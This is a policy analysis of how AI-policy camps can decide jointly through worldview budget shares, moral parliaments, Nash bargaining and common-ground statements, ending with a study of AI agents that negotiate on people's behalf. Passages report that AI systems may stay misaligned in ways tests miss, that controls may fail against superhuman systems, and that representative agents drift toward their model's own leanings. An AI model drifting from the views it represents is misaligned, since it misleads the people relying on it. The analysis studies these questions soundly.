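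Some people think everyone is entitled to act on their own beliefs, just as they are entitled to their own tastes. Others treat subjective probabilities as only a way of describing what a person would choose, so they find differences in beliefs no more suspicious than differences in preferences. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reject both positions but accept that the second is coherent.

There is also a practical reason to be cautious about calling an agreement spurious: the analyst relies on her own scores for the parties, which may be wrong. Suppose she has overlooked that each party gains 6 points from ending years of conflict over state rules. The party that is right then gains 16 points and the other loses 14. At a shared q of 0.5, each would expect to gain 1 point, so the law would pass the no-betting test. The parties probably know more about such benefits than she does.

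The no-betting test's demand for a single shared probability may also be too strict for people who don't think in single probabilities, as Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*. Many people in the AI debate, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are in this position.

Personal freedom is a better justification for the two economists' bet over their pillow than for a bet made by Congress. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler find restrictions on betting most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds, and legislators also make decisions whose consequences fall on others. Residents of a state that can't respond to an incident never agreed to the bet. The party that loses the bet may also try to repeal the law, so the agreement might not last.

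None of the tests shows that Congress must reject the law. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say they object only to using the gentlemen's unanimity to justify the duel, not to the duel itself. Before voting, the parties could tell each other how likely they think an incident is. Party 1 would stop supporting the law if the discussion brought its estimate below 2/3, and party 2 would stop if its estimate rose above 1/3.

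## Bargaining and dividing budgets between worldviews

People with different worldviews can act together without merging their beliefs or values. They can treat each worldview as a party with its own interests, and either give each party a share of the resources or look for a deal that all of them would accept. Most of the work on these methods comes from philanthropy and moral philosophy, so a legislature would need to adapt them somewhat before using them.

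### Dividing a budget

Open Philanthropy, which funded the Forecasting Research Institute's project, gives money to causes that rest on incompatible assumptions. Its co-founder Karnofsky illustrated the problem in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) with two estimates. One charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages for hens achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if hens count as much as people, and none if hens don't suffer in a way that matters.

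Karnofsky favors splitting a budget between worldviews over putting it all behind the best guess, because he thinks returns diminish quickly. By his rough estimate, giving ten times as much to some causes would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose that holds for ten worldviews, and one unit of money does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Spreading ten units of money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting all ten behind the best worldview does 5 × 2 = 10. The argument fails if one worldview looks hundreds of times better than the rest. Karnofsky also concedes that backing only the best guess has some appeal, because a foundation that achieves nothing doesn't go bankrupt and so has less reason than an investor to spread its risks.

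Karnofsky's second argument doesn't require comparing good across worldviews. If people with different values made an agreement before knowing which of them would be rich, they would probably agree that whoever became rich should give something to everyone's most important causes. On the same estimate of returns, the rich person would achieve about half of what they could have for their own cause, and the others gain far more than they lose. Working on several causes also lets a funder quickly expand its work on one of them if it changes its mind. Karnofsky doesn't recommend the practice to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone confident that one cause is far better.

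In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for dividing its budget between worldviews. It funded each cause until the returns seemed to drop sharply, using cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark. In 2018 it planned to divide its capital into buckets, partly according to its credence in each worldview, and to spend each bucket on that bucket's own goals. It still had to decide whether to treat worldviews as agents that could trade with one another or as factual beliefs with probabilities.

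Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) names four worldviews in *Worldview Diversification*: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation considers the lack of a common moral scale the best reason for dividing money between them. It generally sets shares by how credible it finds each worldview, though it has no precise formula, and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

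Giving each worldview a fixed share of the budget can waste opportunities. When one worldview's best projects come up this year and another's come up next year, both would do better if the second lent its money to the first. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) suggests either letting the sides negotiate or estimating the projects' relative values and moving money until the last dollar spent does the same amount of good in every area and year.

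### Why shares suit grants better than laws

A government could divide an AI budget in the same way, giving a third to fraud investigators, a third to hospitals adopting AI and a third to research on controlling advanced systems. Each camp would get something it values, and the projects would mostly not interfere with one another. But a law that requires a licence to train a powerful model binds everyone, including people who think the law is harmful.

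*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends proportional shares for charitable giving but also shows how they can fail elsewhere. In one example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Completely blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Leaving both open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, but partly blocking both kills all the animals. A half-measure on licensing could go wrong in a similar way. If only a third of countries required licences, developers there would bear the cost of licensing while dangerous training moved elsewhere.

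Dividing a budget can also fund projects that cancel each other out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor undecided between a moral view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, she achieves nothing by either view's standard, although both would rather she bought malaria nets. In AI policy, one camp might spend its share on publishing open models while another spends its share on campaigning to restrict them.

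To avoid this, they give each view a share of the budget to spend as its representative likes, then let the representatives make any deal that benefits them all. In the example, the representatives agree to buy malaria nets. Michael Plant, one of the three, had explored this kind of internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022).

### A parliament of worldviews

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed a model that Bostrom was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord. Someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a small delegation something to offer, though the option with the most votes actually wins. A small delegation can still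 win on the issues most important to its theory by conceding others.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the lottery rule "proportional chances voting". They describe a diner whose 100 delegates must choose between pork pie, pasta with clams and lentil curry. Forty want the pie, which the other 60 consider wrong, and ten object strongly to the clams. Relatively few delegates prefer the curry, but nobody strongly objects to it, so they would probably settle on it.

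The score table shows why the imaginary lottery matters. Suppose the three camps have equal numbers of delegates. Under ordinary majority rule, the mirage and normal technology delegates can pass open release without consulting the autonomous power delegates, whose camp then scores −60. With a lottery, if all delegates vote for their favourite policy, open release has a two-thirds chance of winning and licensing has a one-third chance. The average score is then 13.3 for normal technology and −6.7 for autonomous power. If the normal technology and autonomous power delegates make a binding deal to vote for standby powers instead, their averages rise to 23.3 and 13.3. Standby powers then have the most votes and win.

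The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a moral parliament tool in which users choose the worldviews, each worldview's share of the delegates and how the delegates decide. Some methods are designed to reach a compromise, either by voting or by giving each worldview part of the budget to spend or trade, while others give the whole decision to one worldview. Users therefore have to justify their choice of method as well as the shares.

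Newberry and Ord acknowledge that majority preferences in a parliament can form a cycle. Suppose three equal delegations rank three policies in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the delegates vote on two policies at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner.

### Bargaining over the score table

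Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from a fallback point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. With three parties of equal weight, the solution is the available outcome that gives none of them a loss and maximises

(gain to party 1) × (gain to party 2) × (gain to party 3)

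where each gain is the party's score minus its fallback score. Multiplying favours even gains. Two parties who gain 4 each have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list:

- Rescaling one party's scores makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one party without being worse for another.
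- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the result.

If the fallback is no new policy, every fallback score is zero. Transparency rules are then the only single policy that all three camps gain from, and the product of their gains is 5 × 10 × 10 = 500.

The camps can do better if they can mix policies in proportion. Let t be the share of transparency rules in a mixture with standby powers. The gains are then:

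mirage = 5t − 5(1 − t) = 10t − 5

normal technology = 10t + 15(1 − t) = 15 − 5t

autonomous power = 10t + 50(1 − t) = 50 − 40t

| Transparency rules | Standby powers | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Product |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 500 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.0 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 588 |
| 84% | 16% | 3.4 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 602 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.0 | 11.0 | 18.0 | 594 |
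| 70% | 30% | 2.0 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 506 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 0 |

The product peaks at about 84% transparency rules and 16% standby powers. Beyond that point, slightly increasing the share of standby powers reduces the mirage camp's gain by a larger percentage than the other two camps' percentage increases combined. Adding any amount of licensing, open release or the worldwide halt also lowers the product, so proposing the halt would not affect this result, although it changed the choice under minimax regret.

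### What is 16% of a standby power?

In the formula, a mixture can be a lottery with an 84% chance of one policy and a 16% chance of the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a weakness, because the formula treats splitting a donation between two charities and tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum as equally good. They think people who want to split the donation would not be as happy with the coin toss.

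A legislature would more likely adopt a partial version of the standby powers. It could limit them to the few developers with the largest training runs and rely on transparency rules for everyone else. It could pilot them in one sector, or phase them in towards the end of a ten-year law.

Any of these could score differently from the formula's estimate. If the danger comes almost entirely from the largest training runs, powers that cover only those runs might provide most of the 50 points. Powers that start in the ninth year might provide none of them if the AI Futures Project's range of 2 to 10 years is right and the danger comes early. The analyst should therefore treat the 84% and 16% as a rough guide to where a compromise might lie, then specify a version and score it as a new row.

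### Trading across issues

The mirage camp loses only 5 points from standby powers, so the other camps could offer it something in return for accepting them. Suppose they add money for prosecuting AI fraud and checking government purchases, which gives the mirage camp 10 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. If the two measures don't affect each other, the package scores 5 for the mirage camp and 14 and 49 for the others. The mirage camp does as well as it would under transparency rules alone, and the other camps do much better. The product of the three scores is 3,430, compared with 602 for the best mixture.

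Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example with moral theories. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more, and commonsense morality, under which the choice about killing matters far more. If she applies the bargaining formula to each choice separately, she tosses a coin both times. If she applies it to both choices together, she lets the two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Under each theory, that combination scores 9 and the best combination scores 10.

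The result thus depends on which choices Jenny considers together, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to decide that. This is one reason they tentatively prefer maximising expected value, after rescaling the theories' scores to make them comparable. Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty. Larger bundles of choices leave more room for compromise, but deciding everything at once would be too complex. In a legislature, whoever chooses what goes into a bill controls which trades are possible.

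In 2025, two US senators tried to make a trade over AI regulation. Ted Cruz supported a provision in a large budget bill that would discourage states from regulating AI. Marsha Blackburn represented Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. They negotiated a version that shortened the restriction from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The deal would have let Cruz keep most of the restriction while protecting the laws Blackburn cared about most.

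But the exemptions applied only to laws that did not put an undue burden on AI systems, and critics argued that this made them weak. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Trades across issues need terms that each side can rely on after giving something up, and the undue burden condition cast doubt on what Blackburn would get.

### When the parties disagree about facts

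Philosophers designed these methods mainly for moral theories, but the three AI camps disagree largely about facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer bargaining to calculating expected value partly because rival moral theories may have no common unit of value. That reason is weaker when people disagree only about what AI will do.

Bargaining can then sacrifice a lot of expected value. Suppose the legislators could all accept the second official's weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. Licensing would have an expected value of 34, while the 84–16 mixture would have about 12. They might still choose the mixture because it does no harm under any of the three worldviews, but they would give up about 22 points of expected value for that protection. Without agreed weights, they can't calculate that loss, and a deal that every camp can accept looks more attractive.

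If the camps disagree only about facts, at most one of them can be right, so most of the gains they expect from a deal will never arrive. The three camps expect gains of 3.4, 10.8 and 16.4 points from the mixture, and at most one of these will occur. Their agreement isn't spurious unanimity, because the mixture produces a gain whichever camp is right. Agreement may be spurious when each side expects to win from a trade because it expects a different future.

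Evidence should also change the shares. A funder might reasonably give a moral view the same share for decades, but if a forecast keeps failing, the people who rely on it should lose influence. That gives them a reason to resist any test of the forecast, so it is better to agree on the test before dividing the influence.

### The fallback point

The bargain depends heavily on what happens if the camps fail to agree. Suppose that if Congress fails to act, the states will pass conflicting laws that score −10 under mirage, −10 under normal technology and 5 under autonomous power. With this fallback, the solution becomes about 24% transparency rules and 76% standby powers. The mirage camp now accepts a loss of about 2.6 points compared with today, because it would lose 10 without a deal.

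A party that would gain little from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position because it can more easily walk away. In the original bargain, the mirage camp gained at most 5 points from transparency rules, so it could hold the standby powers to 16%. Each camp also has a veto. Even if the legislators gave the mirage view a weight of only 1%, they could not adopt standby powers alone, because that would leave the mirage camp worse off than its fallback.

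Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely convincing fallback for moral theories, which don't literally bargain. They consider doing nothing, giving each theory its worst available score, and holding a lottery in which each theory has a chance of imposing its favourite option. If the fallback is a lottery with equal chances, it is worth 13.3 to the normal technology camp, which would then reject transparency rules because it scores them at 10.

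A legislature is better placed, because what will happen if a bill fails is partly a question of fact. Lawyers can say which existing laws would apply, and analysts can estimate what the states would do. But the parties can influence what would happen. Supporters of federal standby powers could encourage states to pass stricter laws so that the bill's failure would be worse for their opponents.

### Overstating a view, or splitting it

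The Nash solution stays the same if a camp multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, so a camp gains nothing by claiming that everything matters more to it. That claim could help the camp if the legislature averaged raw scores.

Selective exaggeration does work. If the mirage camp claims that it would lose 15 points from standby powers, when it would really lose 5, the solution moves to about 98% transparency rules. By its true scores, the camp's gain rises from 3.4 to 4.8, while the autonomous power camp's falls from 16.4 to about 10.6. Newberry and Ord point out that most voting systems also reward people for misstating their preferences. They can assume that delegates in an imaginary parliament won't do this, because they decide what the delegates know, but a real legislature can't assume the same of its members. It could have independent analysts score the policies from published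 descriptions of each worldview, so that a camp defending a score of −15 would have to explain how the harm would happen. This would make lying harder, though the camps would still argue over the descriptions.

Splitting a view can also increase its bargaining power. If the autonomous power view becomes two parties with identical scores, one expecting fast progress and the other slow, its gain enters the product twice, and the share of standby powers rises from 16% to about 27%. Splitting the mirage view instead reduces that share to about 2%.

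Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by raising each party's gain to the power of the credence in its view. Splitting a party with a credence of one-third into two halves with one-sixth each then doesn't change the result. The second official's weights would give about 69% transparency rules and 31% standby powers. But a legislature can use this method only if its members agree on the weights, which is difficult for the same reasons as agreeing on probabilities.

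### People without a seat

An imaginary parliament can give delegates to a view that has no lobbyists. Similarly, Coefficient Giving sets money aside for animals, which can't ask for it. In a real negotiation, however, the parties are usually those with the money and organisation to attend, such as AI companies and established campaign groups. People whose jobs AI might replace, or who live in countries without an AI industry, may have no one to negotiate for them. A deal that is good for those present could shift the burdens onto these people.

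The legislature could appoint someone to represent an absent group, or ask an analyst to add a column with the group's scores. Nash's rule gives each added group a veto, which protects the group but makes agreement harder. Suppose small developers get a column in which transparency rules score −1 and standby powers score −2. No mixture of the two could pass unless the other parties offered the small developers something, such as an exemption from most of the paperwork.

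## Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about AI risk sometimes want the same policy for different reasons. They can then support it without settling who is right, and without the concessions that a bargain usually requires. For example, people in all three camps might support a law that makes AI developers disclose what their models can do. Someone in the mirage camp might like it because it would expose exaggerated claims, and someone in the normal technology camp because regulators would learn from accidents. Someone in the autonomous power camp might hope for early warning of a dangerous system.

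### Sunstein and Rawls

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people in legal disputes reach decisions while disagreeing about fundamental principles. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, and offer no theory more general than the case requires. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Legislators deadlocked over whether AI threatens humanity could likewise ask whether a company should have to report a model that copies itself onto another computer.

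Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, notes that people can also agree on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, even if they would disagree about particular cases. He thinks these agreements are crucial for making a constitution, while agreements on particular doctrines and practices are crucial for living under one.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the political philosopher John Rawls argues that a constitutional democracy needs a shared conception of justice that helps keep it stable from one generation to the next. In an overlapping consensus, citizens with different religions and philosophies can all support that conception, each from within their own outlook. Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce based only on the interests of individuals or groups. He thinks such a truce can't be stable, even under a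 well-designed constitution, because it depends on a lucky combination of circumstances.

An AI law is much narrower than a conception of justice, but Rawls's contrast suggests asking whether each member of a coalition would still want the law if its own position became stronger. A large AI company that supports licensing only to keep out competitors would lose interest once it had none to fear, but a campaigner who wants licensing to prevent a loss of control over AI would want it just as much after winning an election.

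Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted researchers who emphasise near-term concerns and those who emphasise long-term ones to cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different views. They acknowledged that such an agreement can be brittle, may be only a stopgap, and may rest on vague principles. Vagueness is a particular danger in AI policy because words such as "safety" already mean different things to different groups.

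### The joint statement of November 2025

The most detailed agreement of this kind is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini and three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen.

It began at a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Over two days, Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

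The first five of the statement's 11 points are forecasts, two of which concern "strong AGI". The statement defines this as AI that can learn, adapt, act independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams expect AI to remain a normal technology unless and until strong AGI is built. They also agree that if anyone develops and deploys it within the next decade, the result will not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, because they think building it would require slow feedback from the real world.

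Both teams thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore human experts on most of the standard tests of the time, but they disagree about what this would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are weak evidence of how easily AI could take over the underlying work, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team considers some of the tests important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

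Neither team would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agrees "only barely", since its members' median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035. The fifth forecast is that AI will be at least as important as the internet.

The other six points are about policy:

| Subject | What both teams support | What remains open |
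|---|---|---|
| Alignment | More research, and controls that work even if it fails | Whether such controls could hold a system far more capable than people |
| Critical systems | Keeping current AI from running things like data centres or nuclear weapons by itself | Whether to allow it later; the *AI 2027* team might, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Transparency | Mandatory disclosure of safety measures, regular independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | What happens after a bad audit |
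| Government expertise | Staff who can track and evaluate AI | What counts as reacting "appropriately" to new developments |
| Spread of AI | Wider use across the economy, including by defenders | Whether companies should release powerful models openly |
| Secret progress | Watching for rapid improvement behind closed doors | Whether automating AI research would cause such a jump |

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that researchers have not solved alignment, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. But they disagree about how important alignment is. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage the effects of AI, and that alignment is a helpful addition. The *AI 2027* team thinks this is true only of weaker systems. It expects the other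 controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

A government could follow the shared advice for years by funding both kinds of research. It would have to choose between the two views if money ran short, or if a company wanted to train a much more capable system while alignment was still unsolved. The *AI 2027* team might see the company's plan as a reason to stop it, while Narayanan and Kapoor would more likely see a reason to check how the company would limit what the system could do.

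The statement endorses neither licensing nor open release, the two policies in the score table whose ratings range from very good to very bad depending on the worldview. It includes about half of the standby powers, since it calls for governments to watch for secret progress but doesn't specify what power they should have to stop it. These omissions are sensible in a statement of common ground, but they mean it mostly corresponds to the transparency row.

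Nobody from the mirage camp, which thinks AI is mostly hype, took part. Someone in that camp would reject the comparison with the internet but might still support audits and a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. They would find it harder to accept spending public money on aligning hypothetical future systems, or the claim that spreading AI through the economy is generally good.

Transparency rules do some good under either team's view, so the agreement on them isn't spurious unanimity, even if each team expects the published information to prove it right. But the teams also agree partly because they expect similar things over the next few years. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI will stop being a normal technology as it approaches strong AGI, perhaps somewhat before reaching it. If so, the agreement could weaken just as the decisions become more urgent.

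The signatories committed to little. They say they are still working together on measures to distinguish between their two futures, and they hope to encourage legislation, but none of them can pass it. A legislator who wanted to enact the point about transparency would have to decide which developers it covers, who pays the auditors and whether a failed audit blocks a release. If it does, the audit works like a licence, and the teams may no longer all support it.

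### A goal that every camp could share

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND looked for agreement at a higher level. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. One is an environment in which people coexist with AI and keep meaningful control over their lives. The other is a global security system that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build that environment. They hope to turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

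Yuan (2026), who summarised the report for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes its central concerns as agency and optionality, roughly the ability to act and to keep choices open. The centre's editors were most struck by the claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the ability to decide its own course. It is a good sign that a Chinese centre wanted to translate an American report on this subject, although doing so does not commit anyone to anything.

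In Sunstein's terms, this is an agreement on an abstract formulation. It gives governments a common aim, and it gives two rivals that each fear losing control of their future a reason to keep talking. But it doesn't help much in choosing between the rows of the score table, because people who favor opposing policies could sign the same declaration and then cite it against each other. A supporter of licensing can say that people lose their agency if AI escapes control, and a supporter of open release can say that they lose it if three companies own all the AI.

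RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it wants to establish "analytic common ground" that goes beyond disagreements over definitions to real-world implications. The joint statement in Asterisk instead defines strong AGI precisely, because people's differing definitions had caused substantial confusion. This probably made agreement easier, since the signatories could then say separately what they expected before and after strong AGI.

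### The price of unanimity

A group can use the score table to calculate what it gives up by insisting on policies that harm nobody's interests. The table below shows each policy's fidelity under each worldview, which is its score divided by the best score available under that worldview. The last column gives the largest loss any camp would have to tolerate. One row is the half-and-half mixture of transparency rules and standby powers from the bargaining example.

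| Policy | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No new policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Transparency rules | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0 |
| Half transparency, half standby | 0% | 31% | 30% | 0 |
| Standby powers | −50% | 37.5% | 50% | 5 |
| Licensing of powerful models | −200% | −100% | 100% | 40 |
| Support for open release | 100% | 100% | −60% | 60 |

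Transparency rules harm no view, so their consensus is 3/3. But their fidelity, the share each view gets of its best possible gain, is only 50% under the mirage view, 25% under normal technology and 10% under autonomous power. If the group tolerates a loss of 5 points, standby powers also become acceptable to everyone. Choosing them instead raises fidelity to 37.5% under normal technology and 50% under autonomous power, but the mirage view goes from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 5. No other policy qualifies until the group tolerates a loss of 40 points, when licensing does.

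Some people in the mirage camp might accept the loss because they are not certain of their view. Suppose a legislator assigns probability p to autonomous power and 1 − p to mirage. Compared with no new policy, standby powers are worth −5 × (1 − p) + 50 × p = 55p − 5, so she should prefer them if p is above about 9%. Transparency rules are worth 5 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 5 + 5p, so she should prefer standby powers to transparency rules only if p is above 20%. Someone who is quite sure that AI is hype might also accept standby powers in exchange for something else, such as the money for fraud investigations in the bargaining example.

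Others would have good reasons to refuse. The 5-point loss is a total for society, and it could fall mostly on a few small firms that have to report their training runs. A sceptic may also fear that officials who believe the hype will use the powers when nothing dangerous has happened.

Five points look small beside the 40 that the autonomous power camp gains by moving from transparency rules to standby powers, but large beside 10, the most that the mirage camp could gain from any listed policy. Using a formula doesn't remove the problem, because each formula includes a judgement about how much one camp may lose for the sake of the others, which is what the camps have to decide. Choosing the policy with the highest average fidelity leads to open release, at about 47%, although one camp expects it to be disastrous. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum fidelity leads to transparency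 rules, and averaging the raw scores leads to standby powers.

The half-and-half mixture imposes no loss and gives the autonomous power camp three times what it would get from transparency rules alone, provided that half of a standby power delivers half of the benefit.

### The case against compromise

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise between people with opposing views of AI risk can work. They say that some measures, such as transparency, reduce risk on any view, so these need no compromise. They see no useful halfway point for measures such as licensing and open release, which reduce one kind of risk but increase another. They also don't expect evidence to end the disagreement, because people with different views judge evidence differently.

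If compromise means doing half of each camp's favourite policy, the scores count against it. Averaging licensing and open release gives −5 under mirage, 0 under normal technology and 20 under autonomous power. Standby powers do at least as well under every view, scoring −5, 15 and 50. A group that met halfway would therefore miss a better policy, even though that policy is nobody's favourite.

A different compromise would require licences only for the largest models and encourage open release of the rest. If nearly all the danger comes from the largest models, this would keep most of the benefit of both policies. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that the boundary won't last, because falling costs will let more developers build models as capable as the licensed ones. Even so, a compromise that held for a few years may be worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider compromise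 healthy in research funding, where each camp can have some of its questions studied.

### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political principle. They distinguish policies that restrict freedom, such as licensing, from policies that don't, such as spending more on defences. They stress the liberal principle that policies should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. It is unclear how to include a violation of this principle in a cost-benefit calculation.

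Rawls makes a related argument in *Public Reason Revisited* that citizens who make laws for one another should offer reasons that all of them could share as free and equal people, and should not rely on their own idea of the whole truth. By this standard, a supporter of AI licensing couldn't simply appeal to a theory of superintelligence that many informed people find unconvincing.

Narayanan and Kapoor think events in California support this argument. A proposed AI safety law there helped to unite people who were sceptical of catastrophic risk. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. But in their experience, many of the scholars and advocates of progress who opposed the bill thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because the bill's justifications convinced only people who shared its unstated premises. Their account helps explain the opposition, although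 both of them share the opponents' doubts.

They conclude that policymakers should prefer policies that people with many different values can accept, and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. In the score table, only transparency rules and the option of no new policy again meet both conditions.

The main objection is that inaction also imposes risk on people. If the government lets a company train a system that some citizens believe could kill them, those citizens bear a risk they reject and can't avoid. The company's freedom to train the system doesn't obviously take priority over the citizens' safety. Governments often restrict people who haven't harmed anyone, for example by setting speed limits.

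Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that speed limits rest on evidence that nearly everyone accepts. If a sincere fear were enough to justify a restriction, a government could ban almost anything that frightened somebody. This reply is strong against weakly supported fears, but less convincing when many experts share a fear and the harm would be irreversible, because waiting for evidence that everyone accepts could mean acting too late. The disagreement is then about who should bear the burden of proof, and either choice favors one camp.

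The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to limit the deadlock. On his account, whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on how their objection compares with other people's objections to the alternatives. If we measure each camp's objection by its regret, standby powers would be the hardest to reject, because they are the minimax-regret choice. But this calculation gives the same weight to losses the state causes by coercion and losses it fails to prevent, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the two are equivalent. It also doesn't discount harms for being speculative.

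In practice, their principle leaves room for some coercion. In the joint statement, they support forcing developers to disclose their safety measures and forbidding anyone to put current AI in autonomous control of critical systems. Both measures restrict companies, but they are easier to justify because people can support them without believing in superintelligence. A person who doubts superintelligence can still object to an unreliable system running a power station.

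### AI agents as representatives

Six people can negotiate a joint statement sentence by sentence, but a whole population cannot. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI agents could discuss AI policy on people's behalf. In their system, an agent interviews a person, then represents that person in a written discussion with other agents while a separate AI drafts the policy.

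The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents acting for simulated people had to write rules for AI swarms, large groups of AI agents working together. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required people to approve certain actions before a swarm could take them. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in a policy written by a group they had no part in. Much of the apparent success therefore came from rules general enough to suit almost anyone.

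The researchers wanted a task that would bring out disagreement, so they had the agents divide a budget between four priorities. For AI in biological research, for example, the priorities were holding developers responsible, giving scientists freedom, funding innovation and restricting dangerous uses. The agents had agreed easily on wording when they didn't have to give anything up, which is also a reason to be cautious about joint declarations on AI.

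Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budget was to the one a person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if their simulated clients told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than giving them accurately, and asking an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. Of the five AI models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large gave them the least.

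A second set of 6,000 discussions used only Google's Gemini models. The final budgets had an average similarity of 75.0 to the budgets of the people represented and 68.8 to other groups' budgets on the same topic, so being represented raised similarity by about 6 points. Every extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. At that rate, an agent writing 100 words per message would gain about 3.4 points over one writing five. That is more than half the effect of being represented, even though message length has nothing to do with the merits of a view.

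The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. In random order, each person joined a discussion with four AI agents, was represented by an agent, and answered questions from a single AI that wrote the budget alone. On a scale of 1 to 10, people rated joining the discussion 7.6, being represented by an agent 6.9, and answering the single AI's questions 6.1.

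Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches their results from the questionnaire given after each process (0.26 out of 0.38 standard deviations). The same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison between the three processes and 40% for ratings given during them. The order of preference was the same on all three measures, but the size of the benefit varied, so it is less certain than it would seem from the 68% alone.

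Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves. Some were less happy, including one who felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". These self-assessments are useful but can miss problems. Someone may not notice that their agent left out their strongest reason or conceded a point they would have defended. The researchers also cite earlier work in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's own leanings during a debate. Such drift could make agents agree when the people they represent would not.

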